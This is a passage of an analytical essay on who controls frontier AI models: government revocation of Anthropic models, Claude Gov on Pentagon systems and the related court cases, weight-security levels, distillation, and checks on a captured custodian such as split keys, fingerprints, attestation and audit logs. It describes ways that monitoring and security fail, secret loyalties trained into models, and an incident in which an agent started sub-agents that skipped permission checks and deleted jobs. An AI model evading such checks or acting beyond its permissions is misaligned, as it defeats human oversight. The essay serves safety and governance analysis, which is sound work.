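Anthropic had also trained a new filter with the government's involvement. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it stopped harmless programming work more often. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

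The government had thus used revocation to gain influence over patching. That may have been good for the public, since officials tested the safeguards instead of taking the company's word. But a government could use the same method to demand that a model avoid discussing a scandal or praise a minister. A company that refused could lose access to its customers within hours, and users might not learn what the government had demanded.

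Once a government has shown it will use this power, it may not need to use it again. In June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without a public order like the one Anthropic received. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the supposedly voluntary testing programme.

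None of this proves that the government had captured Anthropic. Officials named a real danger, negotiated over specific safeguards and restored access when they were satisfied. But Anthropic's customers had no effective way to overrule the government in the meantime, and an administration that only wanted to punish the company could have sent much the same letter. The case supports Farrell and Newman's argument that a state can use a private hub to cut people off.

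### Who still had the models

The shutdown did not affect everyone equally. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic could keep providing the earlier Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos both kept access to it. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been due to join Project Glasswing but learned that it would not get access. Where the order did not apply, Anthropic decided who got access, and it had not explained how it was choosing.

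The order also hurt part of the government. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5, although the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions under existing arrangements.

Customers experienced a complete withdrawal, but it was not complete inside Anthropic, which still held the weights. The licence requirement covered the company's foreign employees but not its American ones, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed the foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, five days before the public regained access to Fable 5. Anthropic needed some access to repair its safeguards, and there is no evidence that anyone there misused the models during the shutdown.

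If Anthropic's leaders had been the danger, the June shutdown would have left them with the model and taken it away from people who might have needed it to defend themselves. Stopping a custodian's own use would require a different kind of order, and someone able to check that its machines had stopped running the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but it did so voluntarily.

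## Copies handed to governments: closed but beyond the developer's reach

A developer can lose the four levers without publishing the model. An army can't send secret plans to a company's ordinary online service, so a government that wants a closed model for secret work may have it installed on isolated systems. This copy is still closed, because the public can't download or study it, but the developer can't monitor its use or take it back.

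Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon made public some details of how Claude runs on military systems. The government did not contest what the company told the court about this, and Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts on 27 August in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### What Anthropic can no longer do

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic hands each model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and then has no access to it.

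| Lever | Claude as a hosted service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene | A safeguard gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the scores |
| Patching | Anthropic can change the model at any time | Anthropic can train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests and may decline to install |
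| Rate limits | Anthropic sets them | Anthropic has no control over use |
| Revocation | Anthropic can end anyone's access | Anthropic cannot shut the model down |

Anthropic cannot recall such a copy, just as Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K3. But strangers cannot obtain Claude Gov, so the public keeps most of its protection against outside users. It has no such protection against the Pentagon, which decides when to install a new version and has in effect become a second custodian. Anthropic could not intervene if the Pentagon misused its copy.

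The arrangement does protect the Pentagon from Anthropic, because someone who took control of the company could not read the military's prompts or switch off its copy of the model.

Anthropic did attach conditions. Its terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence gathering, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing these limits. If an analyst used Claude Gov to compile files on a million Americans, the company could sue for breach of contract only if somebody told it about the files.

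The copy keeps whatever Anthropic trained into the model before delivery, so a model trained to refuse certain requests will also refuse them on an isolated server. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model on prompts that resemble real work, and they can reject one that refuses too much.

A transferred copy also becomes outdated, because it doesn't change after delivery. Open models lag closed ones by six months, so even an excellent copy would be no better than a free download after about half a year. Anthropic can't take back a delivered copy, but it can withhold the next model, which would soon matter to a customer that wants to keep its lead.

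### The demand for "all lawful uses"

For a long time the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's two limits as a danger. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they began discussing the use of Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

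Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

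Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

Shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The government's whole rationale was contained in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

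Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had broken one of its limits. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do this, and the government eventually dropped the claim and argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. Anthropic had to defend itself by showing that it could neither monitor nor stop the Pentagon's use of its model. The same evidence shows that it could not have enforced the two limits it was fighting for.

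The company could still ask questions about how Claude was used. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about its use in a military operation. Press reports, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use, but Michael still listed the question among his reasons for distrusting the company.

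### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, as Parloff explained in Lawfare. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and in August ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, and she saw no reason to think Anthropic would. Officials had also been discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

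The second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny, they read the law to cover the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, even with noble intentions. In response to Anthropic's point about the missing kill switch, they noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". They also disagreed with Lin about the motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

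Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

The majority was right that a developer keeps some power through updates. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, a member of the majority, called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. This worry has some technical basis. Auditors missed the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger had trained into small models, so the Pentagon's tests might miss one too. But this is a reason to check every supplier. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind, and it had no evidence that Anthropic planned to tamper with a model.

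The majority's reading could also apply to developers other than Anthropic. Leading developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, and a refusal denies the customer a function. A future Pentagon could use the same reasoning against a company whose model declined to help with something plainly wrong.

Neither case is over. Lin set aside the wider measures, including Hegseth's order to contractors, but the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different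 threats.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

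### What other suppliers accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the military. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had just gained business that Anthropic was losing.

Hegseth's January order is the best guide to the terms of OpenAI's and other rivals' contracts, which the Northern District of California did not set out. Any developer that signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon after the order presumably had to accept "any lawful use", unless officials made an exception. Amodei likewise wrote that the Pentagon would deal only with companies that accepted this phrase and removed safeguards against the two disputed uses. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised such concerns suggests he expected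 little resistance from them.

Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The government's case starts from democratic accountability. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, agrees that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology, or set conditions on its use, creates an operational risk even if it does not intend to sabotage anything.

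This argument deserves weight because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had once offered to consider exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon phoned in real time. No general should have to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Pettit would presumably object to a company that could disarm a country at will, even if it meant well.

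But Anthropic did not have that kind of power over Claude Gov. It set two conditions of sale, which the Pentagon could avoid by buying from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Refusing to sell something for a particular purpose is different from commanding an army, although the difference would shrink if one company had a model that nobody else could match.

Anthropic defended its two limits separately. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record might show only that someone parked near a clinic on a Tuesday. With a capable model, the government could combine thousands of such records into a picture of that person's life, and do the same for everyone else in the country, while keeping a promise to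 stay within the law.

On weapons, the company mainly argued that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets by themselves. Amodei also wrote that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of professional troops. His point resembles Davidson's worry that an automated army would not refuse an illegal order.

The argument about surveillance seems stronger to me than the one about weapons, because better models might eventually be reliable enough for weapons but would make surveillance a more pressing concern. The surveillance argument also shows a weakness in the phrase "all lawful uses", since the government's own lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is lawful, and a court may not hear about it for years. Still, a gap in the law is a poor reason to leave the decision to a company, which could change its terms when it needs money or gets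 a new chief executive. Congress could forbid such surveillance by every agency, whichever model it uses.

### When one company refuses

The dispute shows how a government that wanted to spy on Americans en masse might proceed, and what a custodian can do about it. It is not proof of an attempted capture, because nothing in the case shows that the Pentagon was planning such spying.

Anthropic was in a good position to resist because the government made its threats openly and the company had other customers and could afford to sue. Even so, 27 days passed between Trump's announcement and Lin's first order. Some agencies cut off Claude within hours, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller developer might have given in during the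 first week. The victory in March also did not protect Anthropic from other kinds of pressure, as the export order in June showed.

Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and to compete for its business, but not the two limits themselves. She said the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Neither court was deciding whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance.

A government is more likely to get an improper demand met when more companies are able to meet it. Suppose each company has a 70% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. With one company, the government has a 30% chance of succeeding. With five, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the government succeeds about 83% of the time. Competition between developers stops any one of them from forcing its terms on an army, but it also makes it easier for the army to find a developer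 that won't object.

The companies' decisions would not be independent, because each can see what happened to the last one that refused. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier that gives in and later changes its mind, perhaps under new management, can refuse to deliver the next version, but the Pentagon can keep using the copy it already has.

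## Why securing a few sites does not secure them against their owner

Premise 4 of the argument for closed custody is that securing the few sites that have a closed model is easier than policing everyone who has an open one. It is hard to dispute that policing everyone would be difficult, because no inspector could visit every computer that runs a downloaded copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out that protecting particular copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has published it.

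RAND expects leading models to take up terabytes, and the size of a closed model also makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, fills 2.8 terabytes if each weight takes one byte. If the machines that hold it can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than a month to extract it. Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights, so the developer can give them software that runs the model but makes copying it difficult.

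### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels, based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who uses them |
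| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
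| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervised access for everyone, eight layers of defence |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

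The leading companies are broadly at SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 post by one of the researchers who wrote the Delaney report on internal models. Anthropic's description of its own defences fits this estimate. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, Anthropic designs its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They still don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack, and Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop these. OpenAI has published less detail about its measures.

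Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. The company does not promise to reach that level alone, because it fears that careful developers would fall behind and the least careful would set the pace. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes to find out how much productivity it would lose by working on isolated machines, but had not focused on the physical security to match. It has set a July 2027 deadline for most of a long list of other improvements.

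Premise 4 is therefore more convincing when the thief is a criminal than when it is a determined state. Closure still has some value against a state, because a state would probably keep a stolen model to itself, whereas publication would give the model to everyone.

### How few is few?

Forethought's report on coups describes frontier development as limited to a few organisations, each led by a small number of people. But each organisation keeps many copies of its models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, so a company serving a model of that size on 64,000 such chips could have about 1,000 working copies in memory.

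Those copies may all be in a few buildings, but the developer often doesn't own the buildings. Anthropic, which is also building its own data centres, expects its weights to become harder to protect as it obtains computing power from more providers, some with better security than others. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company's promise to withstand corporate espionage has to cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Even without permission to read the weights, a cloud company's technicians may have physical access to the machines that process them.

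A thief needs only one badly protected copy of a model. RAND lists five settings in which a developer may have to protect a model: training, research, the company's own use, the public service and a customer's premises. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a model cannot be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Delaney and colleagues want regulators to receive counts of the people with access, including access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable.

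Far more people can use a model than can reach its weights, and some of them use it with fewer safeguards than the public has. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people at outside firms that supplied human feedback to Anthropic used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology. Only those firms had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept from about 133 million exchanges and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

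### Reaching Mythos Preview without the weights

Contractors also gained unauthorized access to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was otherwise offering only to selected defenders. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the weights or reached customers' data.

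Press reports in April had described an unauthorised group using a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. This may have been the same incident, but the details Anthropic confirmed are not enough to tell. They do show that people can gain access to a restricted model while its weights remain safely in the data centre.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers. If the first model is good at finding software faults, those answers contain thousands of worked examples. The competitor needs a model of its own to start from, and the result may be weaker than the original. But the original's weights never leave the data centre, so guards and limits on copying files do not prevent this.

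Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model improves on tests of high-risk abilities, such as coding, hacking and biology. A firm whose 100 employees each used the model ten times a day would produce 10,000 transcripts in ten days, so volume alone may not distinguish an attacker from an ordinary business customer.

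Anthropic tries to make transcripts from its service less useful for training other models. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of what the main model writes between the steps of a task. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company tested these defences by training models on the transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what the new models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get round them.

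Know-how can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the methods developers use to build better models. An employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation, and a visitor might learn one by glancing at a screen. The methods are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, so a company cannot lock them in one place as it can with weights.

These leaks weaken the case for keeping models closed to protect against outside users. They may also slightly reduce the danger from a captured custodian, since its advantage is smaller when others can imitate its model.

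### The guards work for the owner

Suppose a developer's chief executive wants to use a helpful-only model to break into a rival's network. The guards at the data centre would admit anyone on the company's list. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop the executive, who can use the model where it is. A rule that two people must approve access would stop a lone engineer, but the executive can appoint both people and replace one who refuses. Any alarm would alert a security team that also works for the executive.

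RAND designed its levels to prevent theft, so they can't be faulted for not solving this problem. Two of the measures it recommends for SL4 come close: vetting investors and others in positions of influence, and letting the security team refuse to compromise when other parts of the organisation want it to. A chief executive who controls appointments could still weaken both.

A government may not need the owner's cooperation, since it could send soldiers with an official order to take the weights. This differs from the threat RAND mostly assumes, in which a foreign state tries to steal the weights secretly. RAND does warn that companies will have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil.

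Forethought recommends that a company's security work even against its senior executives. Anthropic accepts this in principle. For models that can automate AI research, its policy recommends that developers restrict what every employee can do with them, "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is another industry-wide recommendation that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that shows why the company needs better records. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was neither logging nor automatically monitoring this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents that could skip permission checks,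 and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had quietly copied something instead, Anthropic might not have noticed.

### Fewer people to persuade

Security that makes theft less likely can also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a captor needs. Suppose 300 employees have access to a model's weights, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 26%, and it falls to about 1% if the company limits access to 12 employees.

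Now suppose the chief executive starts using the model against the public, and each person with access has a 2% chance of noticing and raising the alarm. With 300 people, somebody almost certainly will, but with 12 there is a 78% chance that nobody does. These numbers are invented, and real employees influence one another. Still, some experts would limit access to a few dozen people, which is a good defense against theft but would also remove most of the potential witnesses.

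Concentration also makes exclusive access easier to get. A captor who wants it has to control every company with an equally capable model, which is easiest when there is only one.

### Two officers and one president

Nuclear weapons are the most familiar example of a dangerous technology that governments keep at a few guarded sites. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must act together to launch. The armed forces apply a similar two-person rule to handling the weapons, so that nobody is alone with one. These rules protect the public from a crew member who is disloyal or has a breakdown.

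The safeguards on US nuclear weapons do not protect them from the president, who alone may order a launch and does not need the consent of Congress or the secretary of defence. The officers who receive the order check whether it is authentic and are not expected to judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

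People further up the chain could still refuse. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded U.S. nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the military does not have to follow an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, he said he didn't know exactly.

An AI company that requires two engineers to approve access to its weights is using the same rule as a nuclear launch crew. But if its chief executive can order the engineers to approve, the executive has the kind of authority a president has over a launch. The engineers may be less able to refuse than launch officers, who at least know what a launch order means. An engineer whom the executive asks to start a helpful-only model for a security test may not know what the model will really be used for. The case for giving an executive this authority is also weaker. Presidents have it partly because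 enemy missiles could arrive within minutes, whereas a company can usually wait for a second opinion before letting someone use an unrestricted model.

### Few sites are easier to inspect

Supporters of closed custody can reply that concentration helps inspectors too. A large data centre is hard to hide, and a small team could regularly visit ten of them to read the logs, question staff and check which models are running. No team could do this for everyone who has downloaded an open model. If the public fears both criminals and owners, a few sites with inspectors inside might protect it better than publishing the models would.

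Some of the tools for this are in development. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether its service's answers come from a particular set of weights. An inspector could use something similar to detect that a company had secretly replaced the model it had agreed to run. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators normally get. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

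The reply depends on that independence. If the owner can dismiss the inspectors, they can stay only until the owner has a serious reason to remove them. Having few sites would then help the owner, who could shut the inspectors out of all of them with a single order. Even before that, inspectors whom the owner pays and can replace would have a reason to overlook problems. A company can also easily revise a voluntary commitment. Anthropic, for example, issued five new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026. Those revisions may have been sensible, but someone who captured the company could use the same power to end the inspections.

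Forethought warns that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but counts government oversight among those a leader cannot remove alone. Premise 4 therefore helps against the owner only if the inspectors have a right of entry that the owner cannot cancel and that someone outside the company can enforce. If the government that appoints the inspectors is itself the captor, they will need the same protection from the government.

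## What could bind a custodian

Possible checks on a custodian's leaders include inspectors with a right of entry, cryptographic locks and state laws. Three questions help to compare them. Who can remove the check? Would people outside the company notice its removal? Would it still work if the company's leaders and the government acted together?

A rule in a staff handbook usually won't bind a custodian. The chief executive can rewrite it, outsiders may never have seen it, and a government that wants the same thing as the chief executive won't object.

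A board of directors has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but OpenAI's experience suggests that a board may struggle to use this power against a popular leader. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though it did not accuse him of misusing a model. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left the board.

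### Approval by several people

A company can use cryptography to prevent anyone from opening a helpful-only model alone. It encrypts the weights, so they can't be used without a key, and splits the key into shares. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is another point on that line. Anyone with two shares can draw the line and find the key. Someone with only one share learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Using a parabola instead raises the number of shares needed to three, and more complicated curves raise it further.

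To use the model, an employee files a request stating the task and how long it will take. If enough of the people who hold shares of the key agree, they send their shares to a protected processor, which reassembles the key, runs the model and then erases the key. On an ordinary computer, whoever ran the machine could copy the key and use the model again without their approval.

The protection depends on who holds the shares. For example, a key might be split into six shares, any four of which can recover it. If employees hold all six, the chief executive can replace the holders until four agree. If employees hold three and outsiders hold three, neither group can open the model without the other.

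Forethought suggests either this kind of joint permission or an internal service that logs every use of a helpful-only model. *AI Integrity* recommends joint approval before a company deploys any new model, and an independent check that the deployed model is the approved one.

Locking away a helpful-only model offers limited protection if someone can make another. Researchers fine-tune models constantly, and Forethought warns that any such training might produce a model that ignores the original rules. An executive who cannot access the helpful-only model could tell a loyal engineer to retrain an ordinary one. The company would have to control fine-tuning as well, which would slow much of its research.

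### Fingerprints of the weights

To detect tampering, a company can compute a fingerprint of a model's weights as soon as training ends. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code even for a model like Kimi K3, whose weights take up terabytes. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same code.

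Forethought recommends keeping the fingerprint in several safe places and regularly checking the model against it. Some of those places should be outside the company, since an executive who alters the weights could also alter a fingerprint kept next to them. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, so the company could publish it. The company would need to register a new fingerprint after every legitimate patch that changes the weights, ideally with the reason for the patch and the names of those who approved it.

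A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the weights since training, but the model may have acquired a secret loyalty during training. The weights change at every training step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. *AI Integrity* suggests saving a copy of the model at each step, but warns that storage would become a bottleneck. Copies of a 2.8-terabyte model from a training run of 100,000 steps would fill 280,000 terabytes. Another possibility is to make training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could redo part of it and compare the results, but this needs more research.

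The fingerprint also doesn't cover the system prompt. Whoever tampered with Grok in May 2025 changed its prompt without changing its weights, so outsiders would have needed a separate fingerprint of the prompt to detect the change.

### Hardware that reports what it is running

A company could show auditors the fingerprint of an approved model while running a different one. Some processors offer a way to check, called remote attestation:

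1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a matching key with which anyone can check the chip's signatures.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates fingerprints of the software and weights it loads.
3. An outside body sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints together with that number, so the company can't reuse an old answer.
5. The outside body checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those it has on file.

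The software in step 2 can include the program that logs each use of the model. If an executive had the logging removed, the fingerprint would change and the outside body would notice at the next check.

Attestation covers only the machines outsiders know about. An executive could move the work to a rented data centre, so the outside body also needs a reliable list of the company's chips and a way to keep the weights on them. The chips are not perfectly secure either. Researchers with physical access have extracted signing keys from protected processors, and a company has the same access to the machines it owns.

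### Records that the company cannot rewrite

Outsiders need records of who used a model, when, on how many chips, for what stated purpose and with whose approval, because neither a fingerprint nor an attested chip shows why someone used it. If the company keeps the only copy of these records, its leaders can edit them. Sending each new record immediately to several outside bodies would preserve those copies even if the company later deleted its own.

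These records need not contain customers' conversations. For internal use of a helpful-only model, the company could encrypt and keep the full text, and give outsiders only its fingerprint. If a court later ordered the company to produce the text, the outsiders could check it against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had changed it.

Forethought proposes giving people with different loyalties information about how a developer uses its models. The recipients would include officials, expert bodies, legislators from all major parties and many of the developer's employees. An executive could persuade or threaten one recipient but would find it harder to silence all of them.

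### What web certificates can teach

In July 2011, an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar created a false certificate for Google's websites. A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. DigiNotar was one of many companies whose certificates browsers trusted for any site. Someone then used the false certificate to intercept the connections of Gmail users, almost all of them in Iran.

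DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not tell the public. The certificate came to light in late August, when a user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of keys it would accept for Google's sites. Investigators found more than 500 false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt in September.

Public certificate logs did not yet exist when DigiNotar was exposed. Google's engineers developed them in response, under the name Certificate Transparency. A company that issues a certificate submits it to several logs, and each returns a signed receipt. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these receipts. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

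Each log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then does the same with the results until one fingerprint remains. Changing any old entry would change this final fingerprint, so outsiders who kept an earlier one can detect the change. Checking that a log contains a particular certificate takes only about one fingerprint per round of pairing. For a billion certificates that is 30, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

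In September 2015, Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Thawte, a subsidiary of the security company Symantec, had issued it. Symantec described it as a test and at first reported 23 such certificates. Google found more after a few minutes with the logs. Symantec searched again and disclosed another 164, as well as 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered. The logs let outsiders show that Symantec's first account was badly incomplete without entering its offices.

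A log of model use would be harder to enforce than a log of web certificates. A false certificate works only if a victim's browser accepts it, so browsers can reject any certificate without a receipt from the log. An executive can use a model privately without going through any outsider's software, so there is no similar check. Attested hardware could partly fill this gap if its chips decrypted the weights only with a receipt from an outside log.

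Outsiders would also find misuse harder to recognise. Google knows which certificates it asked for, but an auditor who reads that someone ran a helpful-only model for three hours as a "security test" can't tell whether it really was a test. Certificates are also public, so thousands of people can inspect them, whereas only a few people could see sensitive records of model use. Browser makers could ruin DigiNotar by ceasing to trust it, but the auditors of an AI company may have no comparable penalty.

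### Audits for secret loyalties

Auditors looking for a secret loyalty have to consider how the developer made the model as well as what the model does. Forethought wants them to have full access to the model's internal workings and training data. Ideally they would also see the training code, the code that generated the data, and the history of changes to both, because someone planting a loyalty might have used an unusual technique that is easier to spot there than in the finished model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns that current tests can miss such loyalties.

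Prevention therefore matters as much as detection. Forethought recommends that several people review all the code, and that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. An executive would then have to deceive or recruit people in several teams.

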